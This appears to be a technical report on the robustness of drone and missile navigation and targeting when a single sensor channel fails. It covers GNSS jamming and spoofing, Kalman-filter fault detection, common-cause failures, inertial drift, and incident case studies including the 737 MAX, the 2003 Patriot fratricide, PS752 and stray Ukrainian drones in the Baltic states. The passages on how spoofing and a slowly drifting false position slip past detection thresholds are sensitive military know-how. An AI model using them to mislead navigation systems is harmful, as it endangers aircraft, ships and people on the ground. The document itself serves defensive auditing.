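# Robustness of learned navigation and targeting to the failure of one sensing channel

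## What a sensing channel is and how it fails

Drones, missiles and crewless boats steer using data from their sensors. A sensing channel consists of one source of information about the world, its sensor, the path the signal takes to the sensor, and the processing that turns the signal into a position, a distance or a label. A satellite receiver with its antenna and software is one channel, and a camera with its image-processing software is another. In a single-channel failure, one channel drops out or gives false information, nothing else on board checks it, and the vehicle may make a wrong decision even though every other part is working.

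Aviation has long been concerned with robustness to such failures, but the concern is newer for machines that use trained software for part of their navigation or to pick out targets. Most of the public evidence comes from airliners and merchant ships, whose crews file reports and whose transponders broadcast positions all day, while operators of military drones publish far less.

### The channels of a long-range drone

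A generic drone that flies several hundred kilometres without a pilot at the controls has a satellite receiver, which computes position and time from radio signals while the drone is still on the launcher. The signals can come from the United States' GPS, the European Union's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS or China's BeiDou, which are collectively called satellite positioning, or GNSS (global navigation satellite system). Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation*, call it the only viable way to give a drone a precise absolute position over long periods. Small drones, those under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), depend on it most. Most of them rely on GPS alone to follow waypoints, stay inside a permitted area and return home, according to Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management*.

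Once airborne, the drone can also measure its own motion. In inertial navigation, accelerometers and gyroscopes register each change of speed and each turn, and a computer adds these up from the launch point. This needs no outside signal, so radio interference cannot affect it, but small measurement errors accumulate. *Navigating Without GPS*, a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a position error that grows with the square or the cube of time. Flying on the inertial sensors alone after another channel fails is called coasting.

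An altimeter measures height from air pressure or from a radar echo off the ground. A radar altimeter can also help to find position when software matches the rise and fall of the ground under the flight path against a stored terrain map. The United States fielded a system of this type in 1983. It works through cloud but does badly over flat country. A downward-looking camera can also help to find position by matching its images against stored pictures, as on the Tomahawk cruise missile from 1986, and some newer drones use trained software to match the images. Near the destination, a forward-looking camera or radar may take over. Radar measures distance directly and works in the dark, but it is too heavy and uses too much power for many small drones.

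A drone's radio link carries commands from the operator and pictures back. When the link drops, the autopilot hovers, returns home or lands, depending on its configuration. If the drone finds its way home by GPS alone, it can return after losing the radio channel only if the GPS channel still works.

Navigation estimates the drone's position, speed and orientation. Targeting identifies an object and determines whether it is the one the operator meant. Either can fail while the other works, so a drone may reach the correct street and pick the wrong truck, or correctly recognise a type of building in the wrong town. Where the operator enters a target only as coordinates, the drone does not use its sensors to identify the target, and targeting depends entirely on navigation. For a small munition without satellite positioning, the Belfer Center expects drift during the cruise to add to the error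 at the end of the flight, so that the weapon misses or hits something near the target.

Both jobs use learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. Object recognition in camera images is now mostly learned, and matching camera images to maps increasingly is too. Researchers have also trained classifiers to detect interference in the radio signal itself, an approach that Sharifi and colleagues consider promising but limited by the computing power on small drones. Most vehicles still use conventional arithmetic to turn satellite signals, accelerations or radar echoes into numbers, and much of their sensor fusion, which combines several channels into one estimate or decision, is also conventional. Engineers can often work out from a formula where it will fail, but they have to find a learned component's limits, which depend on its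 training data, by experiment.

### Jammed, spoofed and corrupted channels

Satellite signals are easy to disturb because they are very weak when they reach the receiver. They travel more than 20,000 kilometres, and Zeng and colleagues put their power at the antenna as low as −160 decibel-watts (10⁻¹⁶ watts), far below the thermal noise. Jamming adds enough radio noise that the receiver gets nothing usable. A jammer that covers the frequencies of all four systems blocks them all at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event makes several supposedly independent channels fail together.

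Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026) reports that on 29 July 2026, Jens Nielsen, captain and owner of a Baltic cargo ship, was sailing between Gdańsk and Gotland when his GPS did not work properly for a full 24 hours. Earlier outages had often lasted about 20 minutes. The autopilot stopped, and someone had to steer by hand using a magnetic compass. This was extra work and less precise, but nobody on the bridge could miss the failure.

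Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. Civil satellite signals follow published formats, so a receiver has difficulty telling a counterfeit from the original. Hunt (2026) reported for CNN, in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, that within 24 hours of the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, ships in the region showed positions at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. Both jamming and spoofing were involved. The false positions were well-formed data, and an officer could reject them by looking out of the window, but that check would not reveal an error of half a mile in open water at night.

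A channel can also be wrong without an adversary, through damage, misalignment or bad conditions. A camera misaligned by one degree places an object a kilometre away about 17 metres to one side. Cloud, dramatic changes of light and changes of season all prevent position finding by camera. The Belfer Center illustrates this with a browser simulation, loc8, in which a drone passes 44 checkpoints under complete cloud. The camera provided no positions, terrain matching provided 31, matching of the Earth's magnetic field provided 10, and the drone coasted at the other three. This was a single run with assumed accuracies and no hardware, and it left out false satellite signals and injected sensor noise. The simulated drone can switch channels because a failing channel shows low confidence, whereas a real camera over broken cloud might return a confident match with the wrong piece of ground.

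### Why silence is easier to notice than falsehood

Software can detect a missing satellite signal because the receiver loses its lock and either marks the position invalid or stops reporting it. After a successful spoof, the lock and position appear normal. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin that the EU's aviation safety agency revised on 3 July, says that airline crews typically notice the effects of jamming immediately but may detect spoofing late, which makes spoofing the greater safety risk. Slides from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, attribute the problem to the equipment, since most devices accept whatever signals they receive and an aircraft may have no way to identify an erroneous one or to switch it off.

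The difference between jamming and spoofing is less clear in practice. Jamming too weak to stop a receiver from producing positions makes those positions noisier. Zeng and colleagues describe jamming as adding random error and spoofing as adding a systematic bias. EASA has seen side effects of jamming that look like spoofing, and the reverse, and crews have no specific cockpit alert that distinguishes the two.

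False data also spread to every system that uses them as input. EASA lists wrong clock times, wrong fuel computations, and false "PULL UP" terrain warnings that in some cases led to steep climbs without coordination with air traffic control. Some positions remain misleading after the aircraft leaves the affected area. The US Department of the Interior (2026) says interference may disable drone functions including geofencing, return-to-home and obstacle avoidance.

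### How a Kalman filter predicts, compares and corrects

To detect a false sensor reading, a system needs an expected value to compare it with. In most navigation systems that value comes from a Kalman filter, a calculation that updates an estimate of position and speed, and the uncertainty of that estimate, many times during a flight.

Suppose the drone flies east at 50 metres per second and the filter last placed it 10,000 metres from launch. For one second later the filter predicts 10,050 metres, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 4 metres. The satellite receiver, whose typical error is 3 metres, then reports 10,056. The difference between the new measurement and the prediction, here 6 metres, is the innovation. The filter now corrects its estimate by moving it part of the way towards the measurement. The share depends on the squares of the two errors:

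4² / (4² + 3²) = 16 / 25 = 0.64

The estimate therefore moves 0.64 × 6 = 3.8 metres, to about 10,053.8. Its typical error shrinks to 2.4 metres, smaller than that of either source alone, and the cycle starts again. With a less accurate receiver, the estimate would move less. With no satellite measurement, the filter coasts, continuing to predict from the inertial sensors while the uncertainty grows.

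The innovation can also reveal a fault. Without a fault, innovations in this example scatter around zero with a typical size of √(16 + 9) = 5 metres, so 6 metres is unremarkable, but 60 would mean that the prediction or the measurement is wrong. A cross-check applies the same idea to two channels and raises an alarm when they disagree by more than a set amount.

Any such limit can produce false alarms, which are alarms without a failure, and missed detections, which are failures without an alarm. If errors are normally distributed, a limit of 15 metres produces a false alarm about once in 370 measurements, or every six minutes at one measurement a second. A limit of 25 metres cuts that to about one in 1.7 million, but a satellite position that is false by 20 metres would then pass a single check 84 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent under the 15-metre limit. Frequent false alarms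 are also dangerous because they would add to pilots' mistrust of flight-deck systems and delay their responses to alerts, both of which the FAA guide in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* lists among the effects of interference.

The correction step is also vulnerable to a false position that drifts slowly away from the true one. Each innovation stays small, but each correction moves the estimate a little further from the true position, and the next prediction starts from that wrong estimate.

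### The extent of interference in 2025 and 2026

Interference with satellite signals is now common enough around the Baltic Sea and the Gulf that designers should treat it as a normal operating condition. A monitoring station at Tejn, on the Danish island of Bornholm, logged 11 cases of jamming and spoofing in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 30 in 2026 by August, according to Dagens PS. These figures cover only one site and don't account for how long each case lasted.

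Aircraft, which give a wider picture, broadcast their position with a quality code from 0 to 11. A code of 11 means an error of at most 7.5 metres, and 0 means an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles. EASA (2026) treats 7 as the border between good and bad, and calculates the share of the day's aircraft with a bad code in each block of airspace. In its 43-entry ranking for the week to 25 November 2026, Ankara came first, the Emirates second, Helsinki 17th, Tallinn 18th, Vilnius 26th and Riga 27th. Weekly ranks are volatile, though. The Emirates, for example, do not appear in the 30-day table of the same date.

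The year's worst GPS disruption in the Baltic occurred on 21–23 November around Stockholm, Gotland, Tallinn and Helsinki. According to ForUA's *Росія могла влаштувати GPS-блокаду в Балтійському регіоні, щоб залякати сусідів*, Andreas Holmgren of the Swedish Transport Agency said it was probably the first time the agency had seen so many disruptions over several days.

Hunt reports that the shipping intelligence firm Windward found more than 1,100 affected ships in the Gulf on 28 February 2026, and that Lloyd's List Intelligence logged 1,735 events on 655 ships by 3 March, most lasting three to four hours. Pole Star Global's press release *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield* reports suspicious positions on only 231 of the 3,396 ships the company had tracked since 5 March. These firms counted over different days, used different criteria, and sell tracking services, so the order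 of magnitude deserves more weight than any single total.

Later figures are harder to interpret. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British office that collects reports from merchant ships, put interference reports in early August below their March peak. But traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was also about 90 per cent below normal, so there were few ships to report interference. In November a witness told a UK parliamentary hearing that jamming had hit 970 ships a day in the strait in June 2026, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). UKMTO's tracking data imply only about 640 full transits in the month from 8 June. The witness's figure could still be correct if it includes ships waiting in the wider Gulf or sailing with their transponders off. It could also be a figure for June 2025.

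### Measured interference and its source

Aircraft and ship data show where receivers had trouble, but not who owned the transmitter. The FAA's *ACI Airport GPS Disruption Best Practices* notes that jamming can also be unintentional or come from space weather such as solar flares. For the 21–23 November episode, Swedish specialists discounted a solar storm but said they lacked the evidence to blame a state. Two other explanations could both be right. A Danish naval officer suspects Russia, and an analyst cited in Katola (2026), *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, points to a ship in the Baltic with its tracker off.

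On 3 November, aircraft met interference in a band from the Baltic to the Black Sea. No government officially said who was responsible, but Libertad Digital's *¿Guerra electrónica contra Europa?* (2026) reports a suggestion that some of it came from allied countries' own anti-drone jammers. A drone's receiver fails in the same way whichever side runs the transmitter, so testing only against hostile jamming would be too narrow. On 9 November, GPS interference degraded navigation on about 80 aircraft around the North Sea for some 20 minutes. The data analyst John Wiseman traced the signal to a possible area north of the Dutch island of Texel but could not pinpoint the source, according to UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026).

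The evidence that Russia causes the everyday Baltic jamming is stronger, though much of it is circumstantial. The affected areas follow the Russian border and surround Kaliningrad. In ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*, Ivo Müürsepp of Tallinn University of Technology describes a reported network of small jammers on Russian mobile-phone towers, each reaching about 25 kilometres. Their main purpose is to protect Russian sites from Ukrainian drones. Drones from that war have strayed into the Baltic states.

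Published accounts disagree about who is responsible for the interference in the Gulf. The National calls Iran the primary instigator, and the Belfer Center attributes the disruption of over a thousand ships in one day to Iranian forces. Hunt says all sides in conflict zones use jamming and spoofing. In The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf are experiencing navigation*, analysts at the tracking service Starboard name the United Arab Emirates and Qatar as possible sources alongside Iran, because interference can also hinder strikes with satellite-guided weapons.

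## Finding the decisions that rest on one channel

A list of a system's sensors may not show which decisions depend on only one of them. The long-range drone described above carries a satellite receiver, inertial sensors, an altimeter and a camera, but its decision to turn back at a border may rely on the satellite position alone. An assessor therefore starts with the decisions and traces each one back to the signals it uses.

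### The dependency audit

The audit has four steps:

1. List every decision the system makes without a person, including undramatic ones such as carrying on along the route or discarding a reading.
2. Trace each decision back through the software to the physical signals behind it.
3. For each signal, work out what the system does if the signal goes silent, and what it does if the signal is false but well-formed.
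4. Look for causes that could make several of those signals wrong together.

For a typical drone the first three steps might produce a table like this one:

| Decision | Signals behind it | If the position or image is missing | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the route | Satellite position, inertial sensors | The drone coasts and its error grows | The drone flies the wrong route with normal readings |
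| Stay inside a permitted area | Satellite position, stored boundary | The boundary check stops working | The drone crosses the boundary without an alarm |
| Return home after losing the radio link | Satellite position, stored home point | The drone has no route home | The drone flies to the wrong place |
| Accept an object as the intended one | Camera image, sometimes position | No match, so no decision | A look-alike passes |

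Tracing a decision back to its sensors takes the most work, because engineering diagrams often show a box marked "position" that feeds everything else. That box is the output of sensor fusion, so the assessor has to trace its inputs back to the antenna, the lens or the accelerometer. Two satellite receivers from different makers count as one channel if the same jammer can block both. A camera that matches the ground against stored pictures may also depend on the satellite signal, because many matchers search only the area around the last known position. If that position came from a spoofed signal, the matcher searches the wrong area.

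For a false signal, it helps to know how far off the signal can be before anything else on board detects the error. If nobody on the design team can give a figure, there is probably no check. For a missing signal, it matters whether the software treats the absence as information, because a transponder that doesn't reply may belong to an enemy or may be broken.

Shared causes are harder to find because they often lie outside the sensors. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) that complex systems have many such links between components, so it may be unclear after a failure which component went wrong. Four shared causes are worth checking on every vehicle.

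The vehicle's clock often depends on one channel, because a satellite receiver sets the time for every other system. If the camera's time stamps are off by 0.2 seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres per second places each picture 10 metres from where the camera took it. Much larger errors can stop the computer, which also disables the channels that don't use satellites. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation describes false satellite times that are wrong by years or decades and make a drone's software freeze or restart, according to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency relaying a report in The Telegraph.

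An error in a shared map can do similar damage and is harder to notice. If the terrain map and the picture library both come from a survey that places everything 100 metres too far east, the radar and camera positions will agree, and both will be wrong by 100 metres. If several sensors share a power supply, its failure can disable them all at once. An error in initial alignment, the direction a system takes as north when it starts, rotates everything measured from it. An error of one degree puts a drone about 1.7 kilometres to one side after 100 kilometres, and it also affects any camera that relies on the same heading.

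### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose that two channels are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are wrong is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 per cent.

Now suppose that half of each channel's failures come from a cause that hits both, such as a jammer or a bad map. That cause is present 5 per cent of the time, and both channels are then wrong. In the other 95 per cent, each channel still fails on its own often enough to bring its total to 10 per cent, which works out at 0.05 / 0.95 = 5.3 per cent. The chance that both are wrong becomes

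0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053, or about 5 per cent.

The backup is thus five times less useful than the first calculation suggested, although neither channel has become any worse. A third channel that is exposed to the same cause barely helps:

| Share of each channel's failures with a common cause | Two channels both wrong | Three channels all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
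| 25% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

If even 10 per cent of failures have a common cause, the three-channel system is ten times more likely to fail completely. A third sensor that fails for different reasons would be a better use of money than another of the same kind.

The figures understate the problem for cross-checks. Comparing two channels usually reveals a fault when they fail for unrelated reasons, because their wrong answers differ, but channels that share a bad map can give the same wrong answer and pass. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan with seven people on board after water had frozen inside two of its three angle-of-attack sensors. France's accident investigators, the BEA, found that the two had stuck at nearly the same value, so the sensor that disagreed with the others was the one still working.

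Testing each channel separately cannot reveal a common cause of failure, because each channel is wrong 10 per cent of the time whether or not there is one. Detecting it requires running the channels together and counting how often the second is wrong when the first is. That rate is 10 per cent if the failures are independent and about 53 per cent if half of them are shared. A hundred joint trials would normally be enough to tell these apart, since if half the failures are shared, the chance of seeing no joint failure is below one in 200. But the trials can reveal a shared cause only if it is present, so a hundred flights in clear weather with no jammer would not show whether cloud or jamming makes both channels fail.

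### The 737 MAX and its unused second sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a control function called MCAS read only one of them on any given flight. Each sensor is a small vane on the side of the nose that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. Too large an angle means that the wings are about to stall. When the sensor MCAS was reading indicated a high angle in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the tailplane by up to 2.5 degrees at a time to push the nose down, and it could do so repeatedly.

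Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, found in their 2019 final report that a replacement angle-of-attack vane fitted the day before the crash read 21 degrees too high. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Shortly after take-off, its left vane read about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15.

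A dependency audit would have exposed the design if it had recorded that the command to push the nose down relied on one vane, and that a false reading would cause repeated dives. Boeing had counted on the pilots to recognise and correct a false activation within seconds. But the same false reading also shook the captain's control column and corrupted his airspeed and altitude displays, so the crew faced several alarms with one hidden cause. A cockpit message that the vanes disagreed should have helped, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

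Investigators agree that MCAS depended on a single vane but disagree about why the Ethiopian vane failed. Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault dating from production, while their American and French counterparts thought a bird strike was more likely. How much maintenance and the crews' actions contributed is also disputed. The remedy is the same in any case, because comparing the two vanes would have caught an error of 21 or 60 degrees whatever its cause. The version that the FAA approved in 2020 compares the vanes and switches MCAS off when they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Two sensors cannot show which of them is right, so the software stops acting on either. An airliner can fly safely without MCAS, but a drone over open sea must still choose a course after its software rejects its position estimate.

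### The Patriot battery and the missing reply

On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's radar measured the aircraft correctly, but the software used the shape and speed of the descent to classify it, wrongly, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery appeared to be the supposed missile's target.

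The system had a check against this, called IFF (identification friend or foe). A Patriot sends a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The Tornado did not reply, but that was only weak evidence of an enemy, because a faulty transponder or a wrong code produces the same silence as a real missile. The crew treated the silence as consistent with a missile, which left the radar track as their only working channel. They had about a minute to decide.

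The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of electrical power. It also found that the missile battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query, which might have provided a second way to identify the aircraft. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. The battery was also working alone because its communications equipment had not arrived, so nobody with a wider radar picture could warn it that a friendly aircraft was due on that path.

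The transponder diagnosis is an inference from the wreck and is somewhat uncertain. Official accounts also differ in emphasis. The British board listed failings on the aircraft, at the battery and in airspace control. The US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed all the Patriot's operations in the war and in 2005 criticised the whole system for unreliable identification, too little exchange of information between units and too much automation. On its reading, a repaired transponder would have saved this aircraft, but others would still have been at risk.

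### Flight PS752 and the wrong north

An alignment error was the shared cause in Iran's account of the downing of flight PS752. On 8 January 2020, an air-defence unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired two missiles at the Ukrainian Boeing 737 just after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its forces expected retaliation.

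Iran's civil accident investigators wrote in their final report of 2021 that the unit had changed position that night and that its crew had failed to reset north afterwards. Every direction on its display was therefore wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away to the north-west appeared as a target approaching Tehran from the south-west. The investigators also wrote that the operator reported the target but his message never reached the command centre, and that he fired without the required authorisation.

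An error in the north reference corrupts the target's bearing, its heading and its apparent approach to the city. Because all three depend on the same reference, they agree with one another and look like separate confirmations. Height, speed, rate of climb and a civil aircraft's transponder signal do not depend on north. The missing alignment check would have been simple, because airliners leave a known runway in a known direction, and a display turned by 107 degrees shows each of them in the wrong place.

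A forensic team set up by the Canadian government also published its findings in 2021. It found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but it did not accept the misalignment as a sufficient explanation. It said Iran had offered little evidence for its account and had not explained the larger failures, including the decision to keep the airspace open. Iran admits that the missiles were fired and which force fired them, so both facts are established, but the 107-degree error is known only from Iran's account. Even if that figure is exact, the unaffected measurements should have given a trained crew reason to hesitate, so the misalignment can explain why the aircraft seemed to come from the wrong direction but not why the crew fired.

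### The drones that strayed into Finland and the Baltic states

The Ukrainian drone incursions into NATO countries in 2026 are well documented, but there is no comparable accident report for them, and the published accounts cite no navigation log from a recovered drone. In late March, drones came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours, according to Military Times. One struck the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Four more came down in south-eastern Finland in March and April. ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) reports that by late November Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, had counted 39 drones in the country's airspace on 12 separate days, and that six of the drones crashed there.

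Finland has come closest to an official explanation. In September its border guard and police concluded that the four drones came from Ukraine and had not been aimed at Finland. The weather and strong jamming of satellite navigation in the eastern Gulf of Finland had together thrown them off course, according to *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Finnish regulator Traficom had separately recorded that interference increased that spring, in *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026). Investigators could trace the drones' paths only over the Gulf and do not know where the flights began, according to Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026).

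A drone that can measure its position over the ground corrects for wind, so if wind carried these drones away, they probably had no accurate substitute for the satellite channel. An unmeasured crosswind of 10 metres per second moves a drone 36 kilometres sideways in an hour. That is about enough to explain Auvere, but not Kouvola, one of the Finnish crash sites, which is more than 100 kilometres from the Russian ports of Ust-Luga and Primorsk. Wind alone would take about three hours to carry a drone that far, so a false position or heading, or a long flight past the intended destination, probably contributed as well.

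#### Side effects of jamming

On this explanation, Russia jams to protect its ports and has no particular interest in where the drones go next. The Finnish finding and the location of the Auvere strike both support it. European Pravda's *В Финляндии завершили расследование инцидентов с украинскими дронами* (2026), relaying the Finnish broadcaster Yle, places the jamming in Kaliningrad and describes the drones as redirected to Finland, but the official statement that Reuters quoted contains neither claim. Kaliningrad is also an unlikely source because signals at satellite-navigation frequencies travel roughly in straight lines. A jammer on a 100-metre mast can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from no more than about 80 kilometres away, and the eastern Gulf is over 600 kilometres from Kaliningrad. Jammers near the ports, like the phone-mast transmitters with a 25-kilometre range that Ivo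 Müürsepp described, are a much likelier source of interference with low-flying drones.

#### Deliberate redirection

*Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian official accused Russia of spoofing drones so that they would hit Baltic countries. Faragher proposes that false signals make a drone compute a position much deeper inside Russia than its real one, so it steers west to correct an error that does not exist. UNIAN reports that Mārtiņš Vargulis, a former senior official in Latvia's defence ministry, told The Times that stray drones let Russia test NATO's reactions and cause political trouble very cheaply.

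A motive doesn't show that anyone acted on it. A false position chosen only to keep drones away from Ust-Luga would also push some of them west, so proof of spoofing would not show that anyone meant to send them there. Military Times reported in March that Western officials were describing the incursions as accidents. Herem puts the number of drones sent against targets near Estonia in the thousands, so the 39 that crossed the border are 2 per cent at most. That share would be low for a systematic campaign, which weakly supports the officials' view, but it does not rule out an occasional deliberate diversion.

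#### Ordinary drift

Some of the targets lay up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory, and Military Times notes that small navigational errors grow over such distances. But each good satellite position removes most of the drift, so drift builds up only while a drone flies without them. That requires an earlier cause, such as jamming, a broken receiver or a design that does without satellites. Drift is weakest as an independent explanation in the Finnish case. The authorities first identified one wreck as an AN-196, a large drone with a range of 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres. The drones turned out to be much smaller, with an estimated range of about 700 kilometres, and a Finnish colonel, Jyri Kosola, said that they could not have reached Finland from Ukraine, according to Defence24's *Fallen drone mystery*. An expert who reported to the Finnish forces thought that someone might have smuggled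 them into Russia or Belarus and launched them there, which would have shortened the flight and left less time for drift.

Herem adds two possible explanations that don't involve radio interference. Someone may have made a mistake in the drone's settings before launch, or Russian air defence may have physically damaged it. Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat* reports that Moscow instead accuses Kyiv of using NATO airspace as cover. Herem sees no evidence for this, and the drone parts recovered in Estonia have not proved it.

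It is hard to tell from a flight path why a drone changed course, as the night of 10–11 November shows. One drone entered Lithuania from Belarus, crossed briefly into Poland, returned to Lithuania and passed near Kaunas while NATO aircraft tried twice to shoot it down. ABC Color's *Drones se adentran en el espacio aéreo báltico y obligan al despegue* (2026) reports that Lithuania's chief of defence, Giedrius Premeneckas, called it reasonable to suppose that the drone was part of the attack on Ust-Luga and that countermeasures had diverted it. Herem, speaking of a drone that had flown over Lithuania and Latvia that night before reaching Estonia, said that nobody could substantiate a reason for its change of course. Premeneckas may be right, but he made this inference within hours of the event.

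#### The oil depot at Rēzekne

The May strike on a Latvian oil depot may have involved a second channel, the drones' cameras. The Latvian National Armed Forces found four damaged tanks, all empty. European Pravda reports in *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026) that Modris Kairišs, who heads the forces' centre for unmanned systems, later noted that two drones had hit the same point and suggested that target-recognition software had guided them. On his account, a jammed drone cannot detect that it is over Latvia, and its camera software finds tanks that look like its intended targets in Russia.

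If Kairišs is right, the recognition software correctly identified oil tanks, but after the satellite channel failed, nothing on board could tell whether they were the intended ones. The two drones could also have reached the same spot if the same false satellite signal shifted the same programmed coordinates. That would be a common-cause failure without any learned component, but the shifted point would have to fall on an oil depot by coincidence. Kairišs's suggestion is therefore the more natural reading if both drones did hit the tanks. Two accounts cast doubt on whether they did. The armed forces' first statement mentioned debris at the depot and a continuing search for the second drone's crash site, while Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* reports that the two crashed near the facility on successive days.

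#### What the audit can use without a verdict

In most of the rival explanations, the satellite channel failed and the drone lacked the safeguard of an independent position measurement. A rule that ends the flight at a border would not have replaced that safeguard if it used the same receiver, because a spoofed drone can cross the border while its computed position stays inside Russia.

The explanations call for different repairs. A jammed drone needs a backup accurate enough for the rest of the flight, or a safe way to stop. A spoofed drone needs a comparison that detects the false position while the backup is still accurate. Neither repair would fix a wrong setting entered before launch, because every channel would correctly guide the drone to the wrong point. Only a check on the ground could catch that error.

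## Calculating how long an inertial backup stays accurate

A drone that loses satellite positioning can navigate with its inertial sensors for a limited time. An assessor can estimate that time from the sensors' data sheet and the largest position error the flight can tolerate.

### From acceleration to position

An inertial unit normally contains three accelerometers and three gyroscopes, one of each per axis. The computer uses the gyroscope readings to track the drone's attitude, which is the way it points and leans. It uses the attitude to convert the accelerometer readings into north, east and vertical components, and removes gravity. It then adds up the remaining acceleration over time to get the velocity, and adds up the velocity to get the position.

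Every sensor has a bias, a small error that stays roughly constant. An accelerometer with a bias of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a false speed of 0.1 metres per second after ten seconds and 0.6 after a minute. The position error therefore grows faster the longer the drone flies. For a bias b and a time t it is

½ × b × t²

A bias of one thousandth of gravity gives an error of about 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

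A gyroscope's bias, usually called drift, tilts the computed horizon. Part of gravity then looks like sideways acceleration, and because the tilt keeps growing, so does the false acceleration. With g for gravity and d for the drift in radians per second, the position error is

⅙ × g × d × t³

A gyroscope drift of 10 degrees an hour causes a position error of about 17 metres after one minute and 17 kilometres after ten. The gyroscope and accelerometer contribute about equally to the error in the first minute, but after ten minutes the gyroscope's contribution is ten times the accelerometer's. VectorNav, a manufacturer of inertial sensors, says this is why buyers look first at the gyroscope.

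Random noise adds two more terms, which grow with t to the power of 1.5 and 2.5. In cheap units they are small compared with the errors from the biases. But with VectorNav's typical values for a high-grade unit, gyroscope noise accounts for about two thirds of the error after ten minutes, so a calculation based on the biases alone would underestimate it.

### When the Earth's curvature matters

Both formulas treat the Earth as flat. In fact, the direction of "down" changes by one degree every 60 nautical miles (111 kilometres), and the computer turns its horizon to match the distance it has calculated. If a tilt has produced false motion, this adjustment reduces the tilt, then overshoots, and the error swings back in what is called the Schuler oscillation. The US Air Force Academy course text *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation* gives its period as about 84.4 minutes, calculated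 as 2π√(R/g), where R is the Earth's radius and g is gravitational acceleration.

The oscillation keeps the error from an accelerometer bias of one thousandth of gravity below about 13 kilometres. The error from gyroscope drift still grows without limit, but on average only linearly, by 111 kilometres an hour for each degree per hour of drift. The short-term formulas overstate the error by at most 5 per cent after ten minutes and by about 20 per cent after twenty. They are no longer usable after an hour, when the cubic formula gives 3,700 kilometres for a drift of 10 degrees per hour, compared with about 1,350 when the calculation includes the Earth's curvature.

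A short drift test can mislead because it may end when the oscillation is near zero. USAFA recommends runs of at least 85 minutes. Height needs separate treatment because inertial height error grows exponentially, as the textbook *Global Positioning Systems, Inertial Navigation, and Integration* explains. A coasting drone therefore also depends on its altimeter.

### Sensor grades and a flight of 1,000 kilometres

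Manufacturers sort inertial units into grades. The biases below, and the errors after one and ten minutes, are VectorNav's representative values. The last column applies the long-term drift rates to a drone flying at 50 metres per second, which takes about five and a half hours to cover 1,000 kilometres.

| Grade | Accelerometer bias (thousandths of gravity) | Gyroscope drift (degrees an hour) | Error after 1 minute | Error after 10 minutes | Error after 1,000 km |
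|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 10 | 100 | 400 m | 200 km | No usable position |
| Industrial | 1 | 10 | 40 m | 20 km | No usable position |
| Tactical | 0.1 | 1 | 5 m | 2 km | About 600 km |
| Navigation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 m | 100 m | About 10 km |

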